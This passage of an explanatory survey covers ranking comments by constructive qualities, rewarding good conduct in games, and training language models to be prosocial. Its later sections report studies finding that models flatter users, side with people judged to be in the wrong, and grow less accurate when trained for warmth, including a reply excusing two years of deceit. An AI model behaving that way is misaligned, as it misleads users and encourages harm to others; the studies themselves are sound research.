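A high AUC didn't guarantee that a score measured the right quality. Nuance had an AUC of 0.88, but Stray and colleagues left it out of their experiment because it mostly measured comment length. The definitions also varied. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' annotators looked for respect towards views that differed from the author's own, while the definition in the table also covers appreciation of someone who agrees. "Great point, I've always thought so too" would count only under the table's definition.

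### How readers judged the reordered comments

To test whether the scores could improve a comment section, Saltz and colleagues showed 460 American news readers comments from two New York Times articles. One article, a list of the 100 best restaurants in New York, had 556 comments, and the other, an opinion piece about political delusion, had 1,317. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions. The control group saw ten comments in the order the Times had displayed them, and the other three groups saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness (later called reasoning), curiosity or personal stories.

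Participants spent a minute or two scrolling through each mock-up on a simulated phone screen while thinking aloud, then answered questions. The table gives the average ratings for the political article. Hostility is rated from 1 to 5, and everything else from 1 to 4. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

| Rating | Control | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
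|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer would get hostile replies | 4.53 | 4.16* | 4.14* |
| Others would treat me with respect | 1.75 | 2.07* | 2.04 |
| The comments are informative | 2.13 | 2.65* | 2.69* |
| The information is trustworthy | 1.89 | 2.33* | 2.35* |
| The comments are interesting | 2.21 | 2.59* | 2.63* |

Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Readers of the constructive comments also thought the commenters were less unfavourable to Republican voters. The ranking didn't significantly change how likely people said they were to read the comments on a similar article in future.

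The discussion seemed better but still not friendly. A respect rating of 2 means "not very confident", and a hostility rating of 4 means hostile replies are "somewhat likely". The evidence for some of the gains is also weak, because Saltz and colleagues tested eight outcomes for this article, which increases the chance of a false positive. Under a stricter standard that accounts for this, only the gains in informativeness and trustworthiness remain significant.

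For the restaurant article, ranking by constructiveness and personal stories raised the informativeness rating from about 3.0 to 3.3, and nothing else changed significantly. Readers wanted recommendations, and one complained that nobody in the curiosity version was "really giving any information". Readers welcomed personal stories there, but some readers of the political article saw them as emotional or biased. Several people also disliked the length of the constructive comments, which one called "a little exhausting to read".

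These ratings can't show how people would behave on a real site. Participants predicted how others would treat a newcomer, but nobody posted a comment or received a reply. The researchers paid them $15 to read the comments, so we don't know whether they would have read them voluntarily, come back the next day or written more thoughtfully themselves. What people say they like can also differ from what they use. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, for instance, people spent less time on the platforms. Saltz and colleagues used only two articles, so they couldn't separate the effect of politics from the peculiarities of one discussion.

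### Who gets a comment they agree with?

A ranking can favour well-argued comments but leave out the views of a large group of readers. A classifier that scores only the text doesn't measure who agrees with it, and may also give higher scores to one group's way of writing. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), researchers at Meta, propose a remedy adapted from justified representation, a rule in election theory.

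Suppose *n* users vote on comments and the site can highlight *k* of them. Any group of at least *n*/*k* users who all approve of the same comment deserves representation. The selection satisfies the rule if, in every such group, at least one member approves of a highlighted comment.

For example, six players vote on comments about a game update, and the site can highlight three. Since 6/3 is 2, any two players who approve of the same comment deserve representation.

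| Comment | Constructiveness score | Approved by |
|---|---|---|
| A careful defence of the new ranked mode | 0.9 | Ana and Ben |
| A long comparison with the old ranked mode | 0.8 | Ana and Ben |
| A question about how ranks work | 0.7 | Ana and Ben |
| "The servers still drop every match" | 0.6 | Chloe and Dev |
| "Bring back the colour-blind setting" | 0.5 | Eli and Fay |

The three highest-scoring comments total 2.4, but only Ana and Ben approve of any of them. To satisfy the rule, the site must include the comments about the servers and the colour-blind setting, because they are the only ones that the other two pairs support. The last place goes to the careful defence, for a total of 2.0. Revel and colleagues define the price of the rule as

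price = best total without the rule / best total with the rule,

which here is 2.4/2.0, or 1.2.

The rule gives only minimal protection. If Chloe also approved of the careful defence, her approval alone would satisfy the rule for the pair. The site could then replace the server complaint with the comparison of ranked modes, and Dev would have no comment he approved of.

In theory, the price has no upper limit when the score depends only on the text, because the comments a group supports could all score close to zero. It is much lower if users fall into a few groups, *g*, each with a comment that all its members approve of. Then *g* comments are enough to represent everyone, and the site can fill the other *k* − *g* places with its highest-scoring comments. These have at least (*k* − *g*)/*k* of the best possible total, so the price is at most

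*k* / (*k* − *g*).

With eight places and three groups, the price can't exceed 1.6.

Revel and colleagues tested the rule on comments about campus protests from two sessions on Remesh, a service for collecting opinions, with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments by each of three scores. The scores were the average of Jigsaw's seven bridging attributes, the number of approvals, and "diverse approval", which is a comment's lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. They then repeated the selection with a fast algorithm that adds comments until the set satisfies the rule and fills the remaining places by score.

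| Score | People with no comment they approve of, without the rule | With the rule | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Bridging attributes | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Surprisingly, the top eight comments ranked by the bridging attributes already satisfied the rule for all ten questions, compared with five questions for diverse approval and three for the number of approvals. The true price for the bridging attributes was therefore 1, and the 1.18 in the table came from the algorithm, which replaced comments unnecessarily. A site could avoid this by checking its usual selection first and applying the algorithm only if that selection breaks the rule.

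This result may not hold elsewhere. Participants voted on only a small share of the comments, and Remesh's software estimated their opinions of the rest. Revel and colleagues suspect these estimates may favour longer comments, which also tend to get higher bridging scores. If so, the bridging selection looked more representative than it was. Nobody read the reordered comments, so the experiment also doesn't show whether readers would feel better represented.

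### Results on live platforms

Stray and colleagues tested prosocial ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. They analysed data from 9,386 people who had installed a browser extension that sent the text of posts to the researchers' server and reordered the posts on the page. The researchers randomly assigned people to the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Jigsaw helped fund the study, and several of its staff took part.

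Two of the alternatives used the bridging attributes. One ranked posts and comments by the average of six attributes, all those in the earlier table except nuance. The other also moved down items that scored highly for toxicity, insults, moral outrage and similar qualities. Both moved a typical item by about 30 percent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards supporters of their own party than towards supporters of the other. The first three rows of the table are in standard deviations, and the last three are in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

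| Change compared with the usual ranking | Constructive posts moved up | Toxic posts also moved down |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.015 | −0.042* |
| Trust in other people | +0.025 | +0.097* |
| Quality of reported experiences | −0.025 | −0.016 |
| Time on Facebook | −0.30 | −0.37* |
| Time on X | +0.15 | +0.48* |
| Time on Reddit | −0.19 | −0.22* |

Moving constructive posts up had no significant effect by itself. Moving toxic posts down as well reduced polarisation slightly, although the difference between the two rankings could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a site can promote good comments and ignore bad ones. Stray and colleagues also cite a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, in which moving hostile partisan posts down reduced polarisation.

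The other three alternatives added posts to people's feeds. Only one of them, which added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum, significantly reduced polarisation. It did so by 0.044 standard deviations, about as much as the ranking that moved toxic posts down. Across all five alternatives, the gap in warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40. That change was just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level, though the reduction in the broader polarisation index was significant.

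Saltz and colleagues had found an improvement in readers' opinions, but no similar improvement clearly appeared on the live platforms. Every few months, Stray and colleagues asked participants whether in the previous two weeks they had learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with others, or seen something harmful. Neither bridging ranking improved the answers. But the two teams asked different questions. The extension also worked only in a desktop browser, so much of what people remembered may have happened on their phones, where the ranking hadn't changed.

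Ranking by constructive qualities didn't drive people away overall. When toxic posts were moved down, time spent fell by about 7 percent on Facebook and 12 percent on Reddit but rose by 16 percent on X, and the total hardly changed. Stray and colleagues report almost exactly the same changes in time spent for all five alternative rankings combined as for the two bridging rankings alone, including an increase of 0.32 minutes a day on X. That is odd, because a simple average of the five separate results for X is only about 0.13 minutes, so the published overall figures for time may mostly reflect the bridging rankings.

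The sample is another weakness. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but nearly half removed it within a week, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout was similar in all groups, which makes bias in the comparison between them less likely, but people willing to keep the extension for months may not be typical users.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changes the ranking for everyone, because writers would then have a reason to make their posts more constructive. Their experiment couldn't test this, since it changed the feeds of only a tiny share of each writer's audience. They also collected 1.2 million of the participants' own posts and comments, but saved their analysis of whether these became less toxic for a separate paper.

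## What goes wrong when good behaviour is scored and rewarded?

A ranking gives people only an indirect reason to write constructively, but a game company can reward good conduct directly with loot, currency or status. A false positive then rewards conduct the company doesn't want, and a false negative leaves real help unrewarded. Both mistakes do less harm than a wrongful ban, but they affect what players learn to do.

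### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a studio runs a well-calibrated prosocial classifier on 1,000 chats, 300 of them prosocial, and the scores fall into four groups.

| Score | Chats | Prosocial | Not prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 700 | 70 | 630 |

Each missed prosocial chat adds 1 point to a classifier's penalty, and each wrong reward adds *w* points. If the reward is a private thank-you note, *w* might be 1. If it is a rare costume that everyone can see, the player's victims may think the studio approves of the abuse, so *w* might be 3 or 6. The last three columns give the total penalty.

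| Chats rewarded | Wrong rewards | Missed chats | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.9 only | 10 | 210 | 220 | 240 | **270** |
| 0.8 and above | 30 | 130 | 160 | **220** | 310 |
| 0.6 and above | 70 | 70 | **140** | 280 | 490 |

The best threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.9 as wrong rewards become more costly. In general, if a missed chat costs *m*, a chat with score *s* deserves a reward when

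*s* > *w* / (*w* + *m*).

With *m* = 1 and *w* = 10, the cut-off is 0.91, and the studio would do better to reward nobody.

The same formula applies to punishments, where wrong decisions usually do more harm. In */dev*, a 2024 update on League of Legends, Riot Revenancer and Riot Heronic put the accuracy of Riot's griefing detection at about 70 percent, called that unacceptable and set a minimum of 95 percent. They didn't define accuracy, but a studio that acts only on scores above 0.95 is treating a wrong decision as at least 19 times as bad as a missed one. That threshold is reasonable for a suspension but very strict for a small bonus.

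These calculations assume that players don't react to the reward. Suppose 50 players from the lowest group discover that typing "gj team" raises their score to 0.9. Only 5 of their chats are prosocial, so the share of prosocial chats in the top group falls from 90 to 63 percent. With *w* = 3, rewarding scores of 0.8 and above now costs 350, which is worse than having no rewards. The studio therefore has to keep checking its classifier against fresh human labels after the rewards begin.

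### Letting players reward one another

Games already reward good conduct without a classifier, by letting players vote. League of Legends introduced its Honor system on 1 October 2012, according to Mobafire's *New Honor System Changes + Behavioral Systems Update*. Players could commend others for friendliness, helpfulness or teamwork. PC Gamer's *League of Legends' Honor system is getting a 'significant overhaul'* reports that Riot later admitted the system lacked depth. Riot redesigned it in 2017 so that each player could honour one teammate per match.

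Players often gave their honour vote to whoever had played best. Riot Revenancer and Riot Heronic acknowledged this in 2024 and announced that players could soon honour several people per match, including opponents. More votes make it easier to thank a friendly player who lost, but they don't stop anyone from voting for skill. A prosocial classifier trained on these votes might learn to recognise the chat of winning players.

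Friends can also trade votes. Riot counts honour from strangers for more than honour from friends in the same party to make trading less useful, according to *Updated Honor Rewards*, a 2022 post by TimTamMonster, Riot's product lead for behavioural systems. This also reduces the value of sincere thanks between friends. Riot keeps the rest of the scoring partly secret because players who could track their progress might focus on the reward instead of the behaviour.

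One rule that Riot did disclose may encourage players to vote out of habit. If everyone on a team honours someone, each of them gets a bonus, even those who received no votes. Riot wanted players to help struggling teammates, but the bonus also rewards voting when nobody has done anything kind. TimTamMonster reported that players felt better about one another's behaviour after Riot let them display their honour during matches, though their voting hadn't changed. The post gives no figures for the improvement.

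Blizzard's team shooter Overwatch added a similar system, endorsements, in June 2018. Players could give up to three endorsements after a match, and a player's endorsement level dropped unless they regularly received new ones. Kotaku Australia's *Blizzard Says Overwatch Toxicity Is Down 40 Per Cent* explains that players with a low level could lose loot boxes and access to some groups. Between 50 and 70 percent of players gave endorsements, according to PCGamesInsider.biz.

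Blizzard reported large improvements soon afterwards. Blizzard Watch's *Endorsements and LFG are bringing down player toxicity in Overwatch* (2018) quotes the game's director, Jeff Kaplan, as saying that the share of competitive matches with abusive chat had fallen by 26.4 percent in the Americas and 16.4 percent in Korea. In 2019 Blizzard announced a 40 percent fall in matches with disruptive behaviour. Digital Trends' *Blizzard says Overwatch endorsement system helped slash toxicity by 40 percent* says this figure was based on the number of player reports per match.

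We can't tell how much of this came from endorsements. Blizzard launched them together with Looking for Group, a tool that lets players choose their teammates, and people may behave better, or report less, in a group they chose. The figures also don't show whether players became kinder or just wanted a higher number beside their names. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Overwatch's new endorsement system works, but makes being nice mean less* accepts that the system worked but calls the result "fake niceness". Fake niceness is still better for players who would otherwise have received abuse, but it is a poor basis for training data because the labels would record what players do for points.

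### Sarcastic praise and polite harm

Rewards for praise give players more reason to use the sarcastic praise that Blackburn and Kwak foresaw in 2014. A player who types "good job" to mock a teammate who has just died can avoid a penalty and also collect a bonus.

Sarcastic and competitive uses of the word "good" were already common before players could earn anything from them. Kocielnik and colleagues found them in 5.4 percent of the Call of Duty chats from September 2024 that were labelled not prosocial. If those were the half of the 10,000 chats labelled neither prosocial nor unclear, about 270 chats used "good" this way, or one for every ten prosocial chats. This count excludes any sarcasm that GPT-4o mislabelled as real praise.

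Sincere politeness can do harm too. "Thanks for asking, but we only play with people from our own country" still excludes someone. A message can also look helpful and be a lie. "Land at the dam, it's always quiet there" may send a newcomer into an ambush. A classifier given only the text can't tell that this second message is a lie, so the studio would have to compare it with where the other players were. The text alone might be enough to detect the exclusion in the first message. But if a group politely turned away every foreign player with a different excuse, the studio would have to look across many matches to find the pattern.

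### Is it acceptable to monitor people for kindness?

A company that scans chat for abuse can argue that it is protecting players from that abuse. It can't justify scanning the same messages for kindness in that way. Rewarding kindness may also require keeping more information. A moderation system can discard whatever it doesn't flag, but a reward system builds a record of how friendly each player is in ordinary conversation. Some players will find that intrusive, and a quiet player may reasonably resent being graded at all.

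Making enrolment voluntary, so that the software scores only players who ask for it, answers much of the objection. But a classifier often needs the other side of a conversation to tell thanks from sarcasm, and the other person may not have enrolled. The studio could ignore that person's messages and accept more errors. Players may also feel that they have little choice about joining if the rewards are valuable.

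Players who enrol voluntarily are also probably friendlier than average, so much of the reward would go to people who would have behaved well anyway. Consent requires the studio to explain what it scores, but Riot's experience with Honor suggests that players are more likely to exploit a system that is explained in detail. A studio could explain what data it uses and what the categories mean without publishing the exact formula. Player votes are a good option to try first because they don't require automatic scanning.

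### Training language models to be prosocial

AI developers reward good behaviour more literally, by training language models to give replies that score well. In 2022, Kim, Yu and colleagues released *ProsocialDialog*, a dataset of about 58,000 conversations in which one speaker says something harmful or unethical. Crowd workers wrote replies that object constructively, based on social norms that they stated explicitly, so the prosocial reply is often to disagree. A model trained on the data learns to imitate these replies. To judge such models, the researchers asked people to compare pairs of replies for qualities such as prosociality, respect and coherence.

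Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, instead steer an existing model towards five values: sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgmental attitude, truthfulness and helpfulness. They first train a copy of the model on harmful answers, find the internal settings that changed most, and shift the original model's settings in the opposite direction. A second model, trained on pairs of answers with a preferred answer for each value, then influences every word. The chance of the next word is proportional to

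*p* × *r*^(1/*β*),

where *p* is the corrected model's probability for the word, *r* is the second model's, and *β* controls how strong the influence is.

For example, suppose a user has a false belief and the reply so far is "You are". The corrected model gives "mistaken" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. If the second model favours comforting replies, it might give "mistaken" 0.2 and "right" 0.8. With *β* = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the chance of "right" rises from 40 to 73 percent.

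The method is supposed to prevent this by including truthfulness among the five values. But users set the weights, which only have to add up to 1, so truthfulness can get a weight of zero. Only the removal of harm comes before the user's preferences. Banerjee and colleagues report fewer unsafe answers on five safety benchmarks and better scores from trained evaluators on the five values. The reliability of those scores depends on how well the evaluators can tell support from flattery.

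### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) directly tested the conflict between comfort and truth. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

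The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The overall increase was 7.4 points, but it reached 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a false belief. The increases given in the paper's summary, 10 to 30 points, are larger than the average for any of the tests.

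Training on almost anything can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the damage, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The researchers had released the work in 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which makes a stronger claim than the later title.

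Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment lacked a neutral control. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with the replies either unchanged or rewritten to be warm. The table gives the three models' average percentage of correct answers on tests that both teams used.

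| Test | Before training | Unchanged replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| Trivia | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| Medical questions | 64 | 59 | 59 |

The models got worse, but warmth made almost no difference. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. This seriously challenges the original conclusion, but it doesn't explain why cold training on the same kind of conversations did so little damage. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of the first and third tests, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for open-ended answers. On a standard multiple-choice test, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models did about as well as the originals. A model may choose the right option from a list and still avoid contradicting a sad user in conversation.

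Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that tone does matter for honesty. They trained some models to be warm everywhere and others to match their tone to the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. The second group did better on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and this held for all three models and both datasets tried. So a developer may be able to keep warmth where it helps, as long as the training doesn't reward it everywhere.

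### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

An answer can be factually correct and still encourage someone to behave badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

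The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Two of the experiments had already appeared in a 2025 preprint. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict and read an AI-written reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the supportive replies, compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

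| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Flattery also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person. Of those who had read flattering replies, 50 percent did so, compared with 75 percent of those who had read critical ones. Yet participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering AI more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Training a model on users' ratings would therefore tend to make it more flattering.

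Neither a friendly tone nor being told that a human had written the reply changed people's judgements of the conflict. The harm came from the endorsement itself, which can sound neutral. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A classifier that looks for empathy and respect might well score that reply as prosocial, even though it endorses deceiving the girlfriend. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so a better classifier could check whether a reply mentions it.

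Cheng and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their experiments, which compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The experiments also measured participants' intentions, not whether they later made up with the other person.

In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng also objected that strangers on Reddit are a questionable standard, because people flatter one another in real life too. Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role we expect AI to play, and that many users see it as a neutral outsider. They had found similar results with crowd workers as the standard, but left open how close friends would compare. Meng's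 objection affects the claim that AI flatters more than people do, but it has much less force against the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply.

Meng also warned that making AI less flattering could make it seem less empathetic, and later evidence supports this. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction made every model less sycophantic, but seven also failed significantly more often to offer support when the user deserved it. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four models, an accuracy instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still caused more of these failures in two.
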